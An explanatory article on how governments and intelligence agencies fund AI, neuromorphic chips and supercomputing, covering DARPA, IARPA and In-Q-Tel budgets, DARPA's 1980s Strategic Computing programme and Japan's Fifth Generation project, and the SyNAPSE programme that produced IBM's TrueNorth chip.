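# Government and intelligence-agency funding of advanced AI, brain emulation and supercomputing, and its effect on the race to general AI

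## How states pay for AI and brain research

Governments have paid for research on machine intelligence since the early days of computing, mostly through intelligence services and ministries of defence, science and energy. They have funded supercomputers, brain-like chips and maps of brain tissue. In 2025 and 2026 they also became large customers of the companies that build the strongest AI models. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this spending brings general AI closer or pays for work that companies would have done anyway. One state's programme may also provoke another state to start its own.

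### Some technical terms

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how skilled those people must be and whether physical work counts, so a claim to be "building AGI" means little without a definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts, but since autumn 2026 US agencies have also used "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

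A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status within months as better ones appear.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 FLOP every second performs about 8.6 × 10^24 in a hundred days.

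Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and the synapses that pass signals between them. In many designs, a circuit is active only when a signal reaches it. This is usually meant to save energy.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. On its own, it doesn't show what the tissue does when the animal sees or moves. Whole-brain emulation would go much further, with a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. "Brain simulation" is a broader term that includes, for example, a model of a million simplified neurons, even if it doesn't behave like any real animal.

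### Who pays

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The United States founded it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the agency still describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. Its most important staff are the programme managers, who define each programme, choose its direction and oversee the outside teams that do the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an overview for legislators, these managers serve limited terms in a flat organisation that tolerates failure. In constant 2021 dollars, DARPA's annual funding from Congress was about the same in fiscal year 2021 ($3.50 billion) as in fiscal year 1996 ($3.59 billion).

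The US intelligence services have a similar agency, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity). It has no operational mission and passes its results to other agencies to deploy. Its programmes tend to have narrow aims. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes five that opened in April 2026, which aim to help circuit designers, analyse satellite data, decode slang, locate videos by their sounds and images, and assess neurological conditions from video. None of the five has general AI as its stated goal.

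The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and breaks codes. That work has needed powerful computers since the 1950s, so the NSA buys them as well as sponsoring research. The CIA also has an investment firm, In-Q-Tel, which it set up in 1999.

Civilian agencies also fund this research. The US Department of Energy owns national laboratories and the supercomputers in them, and the National Science Foundation gives grants to universities. Japan's trade ministry sponsored the Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, the European Commission co-financed the Human Brain Project, and China's science ministry funds brain and AI research under national plans.

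### Programmes, purchases, facilities and stakes

These bodies pay in four ways. The first is the research programme, in which the state pays outside teams to attempt something nobody has yet shown to be possible and accepts that some will fail. On a smaller scale, DARPA also runs prize contests worth up to $10 million and funds "seedlings", early studies meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

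A purchase is a simpler arrangement, in which the state pays for a product it wants. The Defense Department dominates US federal purchases of AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions, and found that the department held 98.9 percent of their potential value. This search is imprecise because it counts a contract's full value even when AI is a small part of the work, and it misses AI contracts whose descriptions use neither term.

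Some arrangements fall between research and purchase. The five IARPA programmes of April 2026 use "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which avoid much of ordinary procurement law. As Smith explains, a project qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- a company new to defence work, or a non-profit research institution, takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants from outside government are small businesses or such newcomers;
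- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

In August 2026 IARPA moved further towards buying solutions through a marketplace. The call for its Solutions Marketplace (IARPA, 2026) invites companies, universities and individuals to submit a video pitch of up to five minutes. Specialists assess each pitch, and if it passes, intelligence agencies can buy the solution without holding another competition. A pitch can lead to a research contract or go straight to production. Among other things, IARPA is seeking software that can write and verify fixes for the "surge" of security flaws that frontier models detect.

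A government can pay for a supercomputer or laboratory and own it, usually buying the hardware from private suppliers. It then decides who may use the facility and for what. A university team given time on such a machine receives no cash for the computing, so the support may not appear in a list of grants.

An equity stake makes the state, or a body acting for it, part-owner of a company. In-Q-Tel (IQT) is the main example in intelligence. IQT's *Our history* states that the firm is neither a government entity nor part of the CIA, though its partners include the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. IQT invests $500,000 to $3 million in a company that will adapt a product for national-security users, or $250,000 to $500,000 for shares alone. It takes a small stake and an observer's seat on the board, and In-Q-Tel (2024) describes the firm to investors as non-controlling.

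In-Q-Tel gets about $100 million a year of public money to invest, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). The total it has invested since 1999 is secret, but German's magazine, *Fortune*, estimates from tax filings that it is at least $1.8 billion. One early investment was in Keyhole, a mapping company whose product became Google Earth. In-Q-Tel has said that commercial investors usually add about $40 for each dollar it puts into a company. This figure doesn't show how much of the $40 those investors would have spent without In-Q-Tel, since the firm looks for promising companies.

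### From the call to the hand-over

A research programme usually starts with one manager's idea. At DARPA the manager must first answer eight questions known as the "Heilmeier Catechism", named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the mid-1970s. WashU (2025) reproduces them in a guide for its researchers. The manager must explain, without jargon, what the programme is trying to do, how it is done today and with what limits, what is new in the approach, and who cares. The remaining questions cover the risks, the cost, the time needed and the mid-term and final "exams". The exams are the most useful part for judging a programme afterwards, because they record how its managers defined success before they knew the result.

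IARPA brings in the future users at this early stage. Rob Rahmer, a guest on IARPA's podcast *Disbelief to Doubt*, calls them transition partners. He describes them as people from the intelligence agencies, often researchers with operational experience, who can tell a manager what their agency already studies and what it could use. According to IARPA's *Proposers' Days*, the manager then presents the plan to possible bidders at a Proposers' Day, before the formal call for proposals appears, and their questions can still change the plan.

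The call is normally a Broad Agency Announcement, a public document that describes the problem and asks for proposals. IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022) is a typical example, and concerned methods a person can follow for identifying a text's author. IARPA released the call on 25 February and amended it on 4 April. It sets out the technical challenges and objectives and divides the work into phases.

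Several teams may win contracts for the same problem. As they work through the phases, evaluators test what they have built against the manager's criteria. A team that does badly may lose its place in the next phase, and an agency can stop a programme early. According to the book *The DARPA Model*, DARPA's projects typically run for four to six years and then end, whether or not the field has solved the problem.

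DARPA relies on transition partners to put its technology into use, and IARPA's results go to an intelligence agency. A programme can therefore pass its final evaluation and still go unused if no partner wants to pay for the next step. A company may also later adopt a method or hire students from a programme that missed its target.

Secrecy varies by programme. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. DARPA does restrict work that would reveal, for instance, how well a military system performs. Each call for proposals states whether the work counts as fundamental research, so outsiders can often tell from the start how much they will be able to read.

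### Four kinds of money

Published spending figures for the same programme can differ by a factor of ten and all be correct, because they may refer to money at different stages of funding.

A budget request is the amount the executive asks the legislature for, and it is not binding. DARPA's request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is $5.039 billion. (US fiscal years are named for the year in which they end.) For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration requested a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, but congressional negotiators responded in January 2026 with a bill that gave it $8.8 billion, compared with $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

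According to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion in fiscal year 2026 for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. This was about $3.8 billion less than the request. The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which includes IARPA, to publish the total. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out disclosing any other classified budget figures for the programme. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the total what the NSA spends on AI.

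The Congressional Budget Office defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment, such as the one an agency makes when it signs a contract to buy equipment. It distinguishes this from an outlay, which occurs when the Treasury pays out the cash. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion in the contracts that Denford and colleagues collected.

A contract's ceiling, or potential value, is the most the government could pay under it. The ceilings for the same set of contracts totalled $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times the obligations. Most of that total comes from contracts that price each order separately. An agency with such a contract may order up to the limit, or order very little and let the rest lapse. Press releases tend to quote the ceiling because it is the larger figure.

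### Five ways the money could change a race

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up or accepts more risk because it believes a rival may get there first. Two states that both spend heavily on AI are not racing if each would have spent the same without the other. State money could start a race or change its course in five ways, and each of the eight cases that follow is checked for all five.

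1. More resources. A grant or a public supercomputer lets people do work that they could not otherwise afford. How much this adds depends on what private firms do in response. Economists speak of crowding in when public money leads firms to spend more on research of their own, and of crowding out when firms spend less.

2. New knowledge or people. A programme may yield a method or a dataset, and it trains researchers who carry what they learned to their next employer. This can outlast the programme by decades. It can also help a rival, since published results cross borders and so do scientists.

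3. Guaranteed demand. A company may build something earlier, or on a larger scale, if it knows that the state will buy. The kind of money matters a good deal here: an obligation is a firm promise, while a ceiling leaves the company to guess how many orders will come.

4. Secrecy. Classification can keep a result from a rival. It also keeps the result from most of the sponsor's own scientists, who may waste time repeating it. And a rival who cannot see into a programme has to guess at its progress; a guess that is too high could make that rival hurry, and one that is too low could let it relax.

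5. The reaction of rivals. DARPA owes its existence to one, since the United States created it in answer to a Soviet satellite. Proving a reaction is harder than it looks. Two programmes that start a year apart may share a cause, such as a technical advance that everyone noticed. Officials who want a budget also have good reason to mention a foreign threat, whether or not it moved them. Better evidence would be a record that one government knew of the other's programme and changed its own plans, money or tolerance for risk as a result.

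## DARPA's Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–1993

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced that it would develop a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had built the first four from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very densely packed chips. The fifth would stand out for its ability to reason from stored knowledge and converse with users in ordinary language. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, opened in 1982 to run the ten-year project, with researchers on loan from Japan's big electronics companies.

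ICOT based its machines on logic programming. A logic program is a list of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Taro is Ken's father and Ken is Aya's father, and the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, it can conclude that Taro is Aya's grandfather. ICOT planned to link many processors to draw large numbers of such conclusions at once.

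In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme with a similar aim. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*, drawing on documents, many from former employees' attics and garages, and on interviews with the programme's veterans. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support, because a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies could use an unfavourable one.

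### How Japan's plan won money in Washington

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested a large new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981. Japan was unveiling its project at the same time, but Roland and Shiman treat this as a coincidence. Kahn believed that lean budgets in the 1970s had left American universities with more ideas and researchers than they could fund. He also thought chips, computer architecture and AI were ready for rapid progress.

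Japan first became part of the argument for the programme in Kahn's draft of September 1982. The draft proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and gave competition with Japan as the reason for spending so much. It claimed that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. The next draft, of May 1983, named the Soviet Union as the threat instead. The summary of the final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), promises defence against "massed forces" and greater economic strength, and does not mention Japan. All three versions proposed work on chips, architectures and AI.

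Congress cared much more about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, wrote a book with Pamela McCorduck arguing that Japan was about to dominate AI, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year. The October plan kept the $50 million, and on 8 December President Reagan signed the appropriations act that approved the programme.

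Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought it was far behind and on the wrong technical path, but Cooper still presented it as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Japan's project therefore better explains how easily DARPA got its money than why DARPA wanted it.

Some of the alarm was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, feared that Japanese companies would take American advances to market first, and he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies to warn them. Partly in response, the chairman of Control Data called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in early 1982. They formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with nineteen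 member companies and received $300 million over the next eight years. Many founding members were wary of government money and its red tape, so the Japanese government's plan helped draw out private American spending without a federal grant. Congress also helped by passing a law in 1984 that cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that firms in such ventures could face.

Britain also reacted, with the Alvey programme of 1983, which paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software and knowledge-based systems. Japan had worried Western governments even before the Fifth Generation project, because Japanese firms were taking over the market for memory chips. In 1979 the Pentagon had begun a programme to improve its own chips, on which it planned to spend $320.5 million over six years.

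### One plan for chips, machines and software

Strategic Computing was unusual because it tried to advance a whole field at once. Kahn drew it as a pyramid, with shared facilities such as networks and chip-making services at the bottom and military systems at the top. Better chips would make new computer architectures possible, these would run more capable AI software, and the military systems would use that software. The October plan narrowed the AI work to vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. An expert system applies a large set of if-then rules that programmers write to capture what a human specialist knows.

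DARPA chose three demonstrations, one for each of the main military services, and estimated what each would need.

| Demonstration | Planned abilities | Estimated needs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (army) | Drive up to 50 km cross-country, at speeds up to 60 km/h, then scout a site and report | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second; 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's associate (air force) | Talk with the pilot in a noisy cockpit, watch for faults, help with tactics | Several thousand rules for monitoring the basic flight systems alone, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible |
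| Battle management (navy) | Infer what the enemy intends, propose and simulate responses, write the operations plan | 20,000 rules; 10 billion instructions a second |

These targets far exceeded the technology of the time. Expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle's vision system needed at least 250 times the speed of the most powerful conventional computers, which ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. Its computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet (0.4 cubic metres) and use less than a kilowatt. Kahn's May draft used the term "super intelligent computers" to mean a family of fast machines for military tasks, not superintelligence.

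Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what the demonstrations were for. Kahn wanted to fund the underlying research and let uses emerge. He compared the demand for named products to asking Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out. Cooper thought that Congress would pay only for things it could picture, and that hard military tasks would drive the research. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's willingness to name applications with much of the success in selling the programme. But it also meant that the teams building the demonstrations started at the same time as the research they were supposed to use, so they had to begin with whatever they could buy.

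Two computer engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented in a December 1984 report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board. They doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed, and Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". He recommended backing powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman think he had spotted an important trend that the people running Strategic Computing neither foresaw nor led. DARPA was already funding the program when the report appeared.

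Roland and Shiman put DARPA's spending on Strategic Computing at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of its existing computer research. This was more than the agency's computing office had spent in its first two decades. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also gives a billion, but it is a review of their book and so not an independent check. DARPA's 1983 plan is a better one. It budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, with a total of about $600 million over five years. If spending had stayed at $150 million a year for the eight years after 1985, the ten-year total would have been about $1.35 billion. DARPA expected spending to decline after about 1990, so a billion is in the right range.

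### The autonomous land vehicle

Kahn originally proposed a robot submarine, which would have had no obstacles to avoid. But the navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army. The navy's secrecy thus led DARPA to a problem that depended heavily on machine vision, which was still confined to laboratories.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over 42 months with an option for another $6 million. The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, about three metres high. A video camera at the front sent images to a processor, which searched them for the edges of the road. The software used these edges to calculate a line of points along the road's centre and plotted a path through them. The control system then compared the path with the vehicle's position,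 measured by a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and corrected the steering.

At its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The camera guided it for 870 metres, more than the required three-quarters of the distance. DARPA claimed that no autonomous vehicle had ever gone a hundredth as fast. By November 1987 it could average 14 km/h on the road, reach 20 km/h, and steer around plastic bins at up to 8 km/h. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, had used a digital map and the vehicle's sensors to make it choose and drive a route across open country, around gullies and bushes. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before. The vehicle met its yearly milestones but never came near the 60 km/h that DARPA had described in 1983.

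Seeing the road was much harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin had expected. The software was confused by shadows, fresh patches of asphalt, dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac, and pebbles that glittered in the low autumn sun. Nobody found a single method that worked on every road. The University of Maryland, which supplied the first vision system, wrote one program that worked only on flat ground and another that handled hills but failed on curves. A third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

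The demonstrations made this worse because DARPA invited the press, and a public failure could have damaged the whole programme. Martin's engineers therefore stuck to cautious methods that would pass the next test. They ran the vehicle more than 400 times in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for university researchers who wanted to try riskier ideas. Many of those researchers had also started late. Martin had its contract in August 1984, but some of the vision teams whose work it was meant to use waited another year for theirs.

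The day after the successful test of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA abandoned the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few researchers wanted to use it. The army, which had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, did not want it either. One officer complained that it was huge and slow, and that its white paint made it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after its first phase had cost over $13 million.

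Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own test vehicle, Navlab, in a Chevrolet van. It first drove at ten centimetres a second. The project attracted far less attention, so the researchers were free to fail. DARPA later funded a successor based on an army truck. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted, and reached 62 miles (100 km) an hour on the highway. That is well above the speed in the 1983 plan, though a highway is much easier to drive on than open country.

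### The pilot's associate and the naval systems

The other two demonstrations had customers from the beginning. The air force backed the pilot's associate with money and staff time. Speech recognition was one of the few parts of the AI research to develop as Kahn had planned. It met its numerical goals, partly because it could run on the faster machines the programme had produced, and was then used in the pilot's associate.

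Roland and Shiman judge the navy project the most successful of the three. Part of it went to sea, as a system that assessed threats to a carrier group and suggested responses. The larger part was at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. Its developers worked in a room near the operations centre, where they received the same live data as the staff but could not affect real operations. They planned five expert systems. The first would track each ship's readiness and help allocate the fleet, and others would compare the fleet's strength with an enemy's, simulate campaigns or draft plans. Naval officers set the requirements, tried each version and told the developers what to change. The headquarters staff came to use this test bed as if it were a finished system.

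This contrast is good evidence that a committed buyer matters, but it doesn't show that the navy's system was more intelligent than the army's vehicle. An expert system at a headquarters receives its information as data, and officers can catch its mistakes, while a vehicle has to quickly find the road on its own.

### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

By the end of 1985 DARPA had spent over $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, but Kahn, Cooper and most of the other founders had left. Those who remained had no settled method for moving results from one layer of the pyramid to the next. Each laboratory had its own hardware, programming languages and habits. Carnegie Mellon, which DARPA had asked to combine the vision work of about a dozen contractors, soon decided it could do better by writing what it needed itself.

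The effort to build general-purpose AI software also failed. DARPA had paid two companies to develop expert systems that users could apply to almost any subject by supplying new rules, but neither company produced a version that the demonstration teams could use. Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who replaced Kahn, concluded that there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving" and steered money towards systems for particular tasks. Strategic Computing's managers were gradually narrowing its original aim of building machines that could see, speak and reason in many settings.

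Parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors, were doing better, though they suited science more readily than AI. Kahn had anticipated one reason in his draft of May 1983. In a numerical calculation such as a weather forecast, a programmer can give each processor its own patch of the map before the program starts. In a reasoning program, it often becomes clear which rules are needed only as the program runs, so the work has to be divided during the run.

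DARPA's managers dropped the weaker parts of the programme, regrouped the stronger ones as "high performance computing", and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a set of "grand challenges". Roland and Shiman write that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of its goals were premature, and perhaps no amount of management could have changed that. The autonomous land vehicle supports this view, since it struggled with vision even when Martin met its deadlines. But late contracts and constant demonstrations also kept researchers from making full use of what they could already do.

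### What lasted

The programme supported several parallel computers, including the Connection Machine, built by a start-up called Thinking Machines, and Carnegie Mellon's Warp. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994, but parallel processing became the normal way to build a supercomputer. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because Cooper had already approved a "massively parallel processor" in 1977, when he ran a NASA research centre. NASA received it in May 1983, months before Strategic Computing began. DARPA's money paid for more designs and gave more researchers access to them.

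The programme's legacy in autonomous driving was its trained people more than its products. Martin Marietta hired many of the University of Maryland's graduates, and Carnegie Mellon had five Navlab vehicles by 1995. In the early 1990s DARPA returned to robot vehicles in a joint project with the army, and this time the army helped pay for the work.

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved by backing networks instead of AI. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web runs on the internet, and Kahn had helped design the internet's basic protocols with the agency's money in the 1970s.

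American forces used DART, a planning program, to schedule the transport of people and cargo during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. According to DARPA, the savings from this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. The size of that investment is uncertain, because much of Strategic Computing's billion dollars went to chips and computers, and the total depends on how much of that counts as AI. The savings are even harder to establish. A faster planner may prevent delays and half-empty ships, but someone has to estimate what the same deployment would have cost under the old methods. DART is good evidence that AI research reached a large military operation. The financial claim comes from the agency that spent the money, and it is plausible only if the savings were very large.

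### How well the two sides knew each other

ICOT finished its main work in 1992 with working parallel machines, but computer makers did not base their products on logic programming. Cooper and Kahn had therefore judged Japan more accurately in private than Congress did in public. Better access doesn't explain the difference, since Feigenbaum and McCorduck had also gone to Japan and come back convinced that the United States was in danger.

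Both governments made their general aims public. Japan announced its project with great fanfare, and DARPA released its plan without restrictions. Americans disagreed about whether Japan's approach would work, which a published plan could not settle. Even Kahn hedged by including logic machines of the kind that interested Japan in his draft of May 1983, which aimed to raise their speed from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. Both countries were too optimistic about how soon machines would reason like people, and this was a larger error than any they made about each other.

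Roland and Shiman relied mainly on American documents and interviews, so there is less evidence of how Japan saw the United States. Japanese engineers followed American research closely. Their project took up "data flow" computing, in which each operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive, after Americans had developed the idea but not exploited it. Showing that both sides were racing, however, would require evidence that ICOT changed its schedule or budget in response to Strategic Computing, which DARPA's files are unlikely to contain.

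## SyNAPSE: DARPA's programme for brain-like chips

Strategic Computing had been an attempt to build machine intelligence from hand-written rules. In April 2008, fifteen years after it ended, DARPA asked researchers to start from the brain instead. Dharmendra Modha, who went on to lead IBM's team in the programme, quotes the call for proposals in *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008). In the call, DARPA argued that conventional computers need a person to devise an algorithm for each task, and that in complex real-world settings they were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems. That range spans a factor of a thousand, so it seems more rhetorical than measured.

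SyNAPSE stands for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics, where "plastic" means able to change with experience, as living synapses do. DARPA wanted electronics "scalable to biological levels". Participants had to show that a design could grow to the size of a brain, but they didn't have to build one that large. Like Strategic Computing, the programme worked simultaneously on chips, their architecture, large simulations, and virtual worlds for training and testing the results.

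SyNAPSE had a military purpose. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), a budget document for Congress, described robots that would take over dangerous work only humans could then do. It also set a target of one million neurons and ten billion synapses per square centimetre of chip. That is 10,000 synapses for each neuron, roughly the ratio in the brain of a mouse or rat.

### What DARPA spent

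IBM's first SyNAPSE award was worth $4.9 million. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, got $5.9 million. SAM Daily's *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008) reproduces an award notice dated 8 October 2008, and SAM Daily lists another from 27 October.

People often put the programme's total cost at about $100 million. DARPA's budget documents, including the 2012, 2013 and 2014 editions, give official figures for most of it. The last column below shows what remained for SyNAPSE after cuts and transfers, so it is closer to the amount appropriated than to the amount paid out.

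| Fiscal year | Requested or planned ($ million) | Final ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 17.0 |
| 2011 | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| 2012 | 31.0 | 29.6 |
| 2013 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

The final figures add up to $77.1 million. The first two awards would bring this to about $88 million, assuming DARPA paid them from earlier budgets. Even that may be too low. According to a news item on MacSurfer, DARPA gave IBM $12 million for the programme's Phase 3, which Modha (2013) announced that August. This is nearly twice what the budget documents show for all of SyNAPSE in fiscal year 2013, and they show nothing for 2014, so DARPA must have used money from earlier years or from another budget line. A total of $100 million is therefore plausible. IBM received about half of it, roughly $53 million according to eWeek's *IBM Unveils SyNAPSE Chip That Mimics the Human Brain*.

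General budget cuts are unlikely to explain the collapse in 2013, because the electronics account that contained SyNAPSE lost only 14 percent. DARPA had also lowered its ambitions. In early 2012 it still planned to design a machine with 100 million neurons, try the technology on small drones and record the brain activity of animals. By April 2013 it had dropped all three from its plans for the year.

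### How a spiking chip works

In an ordinary computer, the processor and the memory are separate, and a program spends much of its time and energy moving numbers between them. A spiking chip stores data next to the circuits that use it. The chip that IBM eventually built, TrueNorth, consists of 4,096 small cores, each with 256 neurons. A signal passes through a core as follows:

1. Each neuron stores a number, its potential, which is its state.
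2. A spike arrives. It is an all-or-nothing pulse, so it carries no number of its own. What matters is where it came from and when.
3. The spike enters a crossbar, a grid with 256 input lines running one way and the 256 neurons' lines running the other. Each of the 65,536 crossings is a synapse, which is either on or off. Every neuron with an "on" synapse on that input line adds a weight to its potential. A negative weight makes the neuron less likely to fire.
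4. A thousand times a second, the neuron subtracts a small leak and compares its potential with a threshold. If the potential has reached the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets.
5. A network on the chip carries the new spike to an input line in the same core or another one.

The new potential is V + Σwᵢsᵢ − L, where V is the old potential, wᵢ is the weight for input i, sᵢ is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't, and L is the leak. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10, a leak of 1 and a potential of 6. If two inputs with a weight of 4 and one with a weight of −2 spike, the new potential is 6 + 4 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 11, so the neuron fires. If only one of the two positive inputs had spiked, the potential would be 6 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 7 and the neuron would not fire.

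Engineers call this event-driven operation. An input line without a spike causes no additions and uses very little power. The saving depends on most neurons being quiet most of the time, as they are in a brain.

### The "cat-scale" simulation

While it was still designing chips, IBM simulated networks of such neurons on supercomputers. In November 2009 Modha's team announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than the team estimated were in a cat's cortex. The simulation used a machine with 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and ran much more slowly than a living brain.

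Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who was simulating small pieces of rat cortex in much finer detail, wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He called the announcement a hoax and said the simulation was less complex than an ant's brain. He objected mainly that IBM had reduced each neuron to a point. A real neuron has branches covered in thousands of synapses, and its response depends on where on those branches the signals arrive. Markram added that the simulation's size wasn't new either, because Eugene Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion simple neurons in 2005.

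Markram was right that IBM had matched a cat's cortex only in the number of parts. Modha had been careful about this a year earlier, when he said of a smaller, "rat-scale" simulation that "it is not a rat brain!" (*IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, Modha 2008). Markram also had an interest in the dispute, since he wanted funding for the detailed approach that later became the Human Brain Project. His objection is much stronger against claims about brains than about intelligence, because today's language models use artificial neurons even simpler than IBM's.

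### TrueNorth

IBM unveiled its TrueNorth chip in August 2014. It has one million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors, and uses 70 milliwatts in real-time operation, according to IBM (2014). Modha (2014) writes in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that the team had promised DARPA a chip with a quarter as many cores, but decided in November 2011 to build the larger one. Programmers could develop applications long before the first chips arrived from Samsung's factory, using a software simulator that matched the chip spike for spike.

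The chip met DARPA's target of a million neurons but fell far short on synapse density. Its area is 4.3 square centimetres, according to Electronics360's *IBM Seeks Customers for Neural Network Breakthrough*, so it has about 60 million synapses per square centimetre. DARPA had wanted ten billion, about 170 times as many. In 2008 IBM had planned to develop new nanometre-scale devices that act like synapses, which might have been small enough to reach that density. For TrueNorth it chose instead to improve the architecture and use existing manufacturing technology.

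DARPA reported more progress in its budget documents. In 2013 the agency listed as accomplishments a "designed and validated" hardware system with ten billion synapses and a demonstrated manufacturing process for the target density. These entries repeat the previous year's plans almost word for word in the past tense. No chip with those numbers followed, so the entries probably refer to designs and small test devices.

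TrueNorth's main strength was its low energy use. DARPA claimed in *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) that the chip used a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests. Gill Pratt, who managed the programme by then, wanted the chip for drones and for soldiers who carry heavy batteries. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that spiking networks had not matched the accuracy of the ordinary neural networks that were transforming image recognition. IBM largely answered this objection in 2016, when it came close to the best accuracy of the time on several image and speech tests while using less than a third of a watt. But it did so by adapting ordinary networks to the chip and training them on graphics processors.

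### From one chip to a brain's worth of synapses

An adult human brain has an estimated 100 trillion (10^14) synapses or more, according to Defense One's *5 billion-transistor chip functions like a human brain*. It is easy to work out how many TrueNorth chips would match that number:

- 10^14 ÷ 256 million ≈ 390,000 chips
- 390,000 × 0.07 watts ≈ 27 kilowatts

This power figure covers only the chips. Modha hoped to put 4,096 of them, with a trillion synapses, into a rack that would use about 4 kilowatts. That is almost a watt per chip, fourteen times what the chip itself needs. A system on the scale of the human brain would need a hundred such racks and use about 400 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

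Even 400 kilowatts would have been far less power than a conventional supercomputer needed for the same job. IBM had run a simplified simulation with 10^14 synapses on Sequoia, one of the world's fastest machines, but it ran 1,500 times slower than real time. Modha estimated that a similar computer would need 12 gigawatts to run the simulation in real time.

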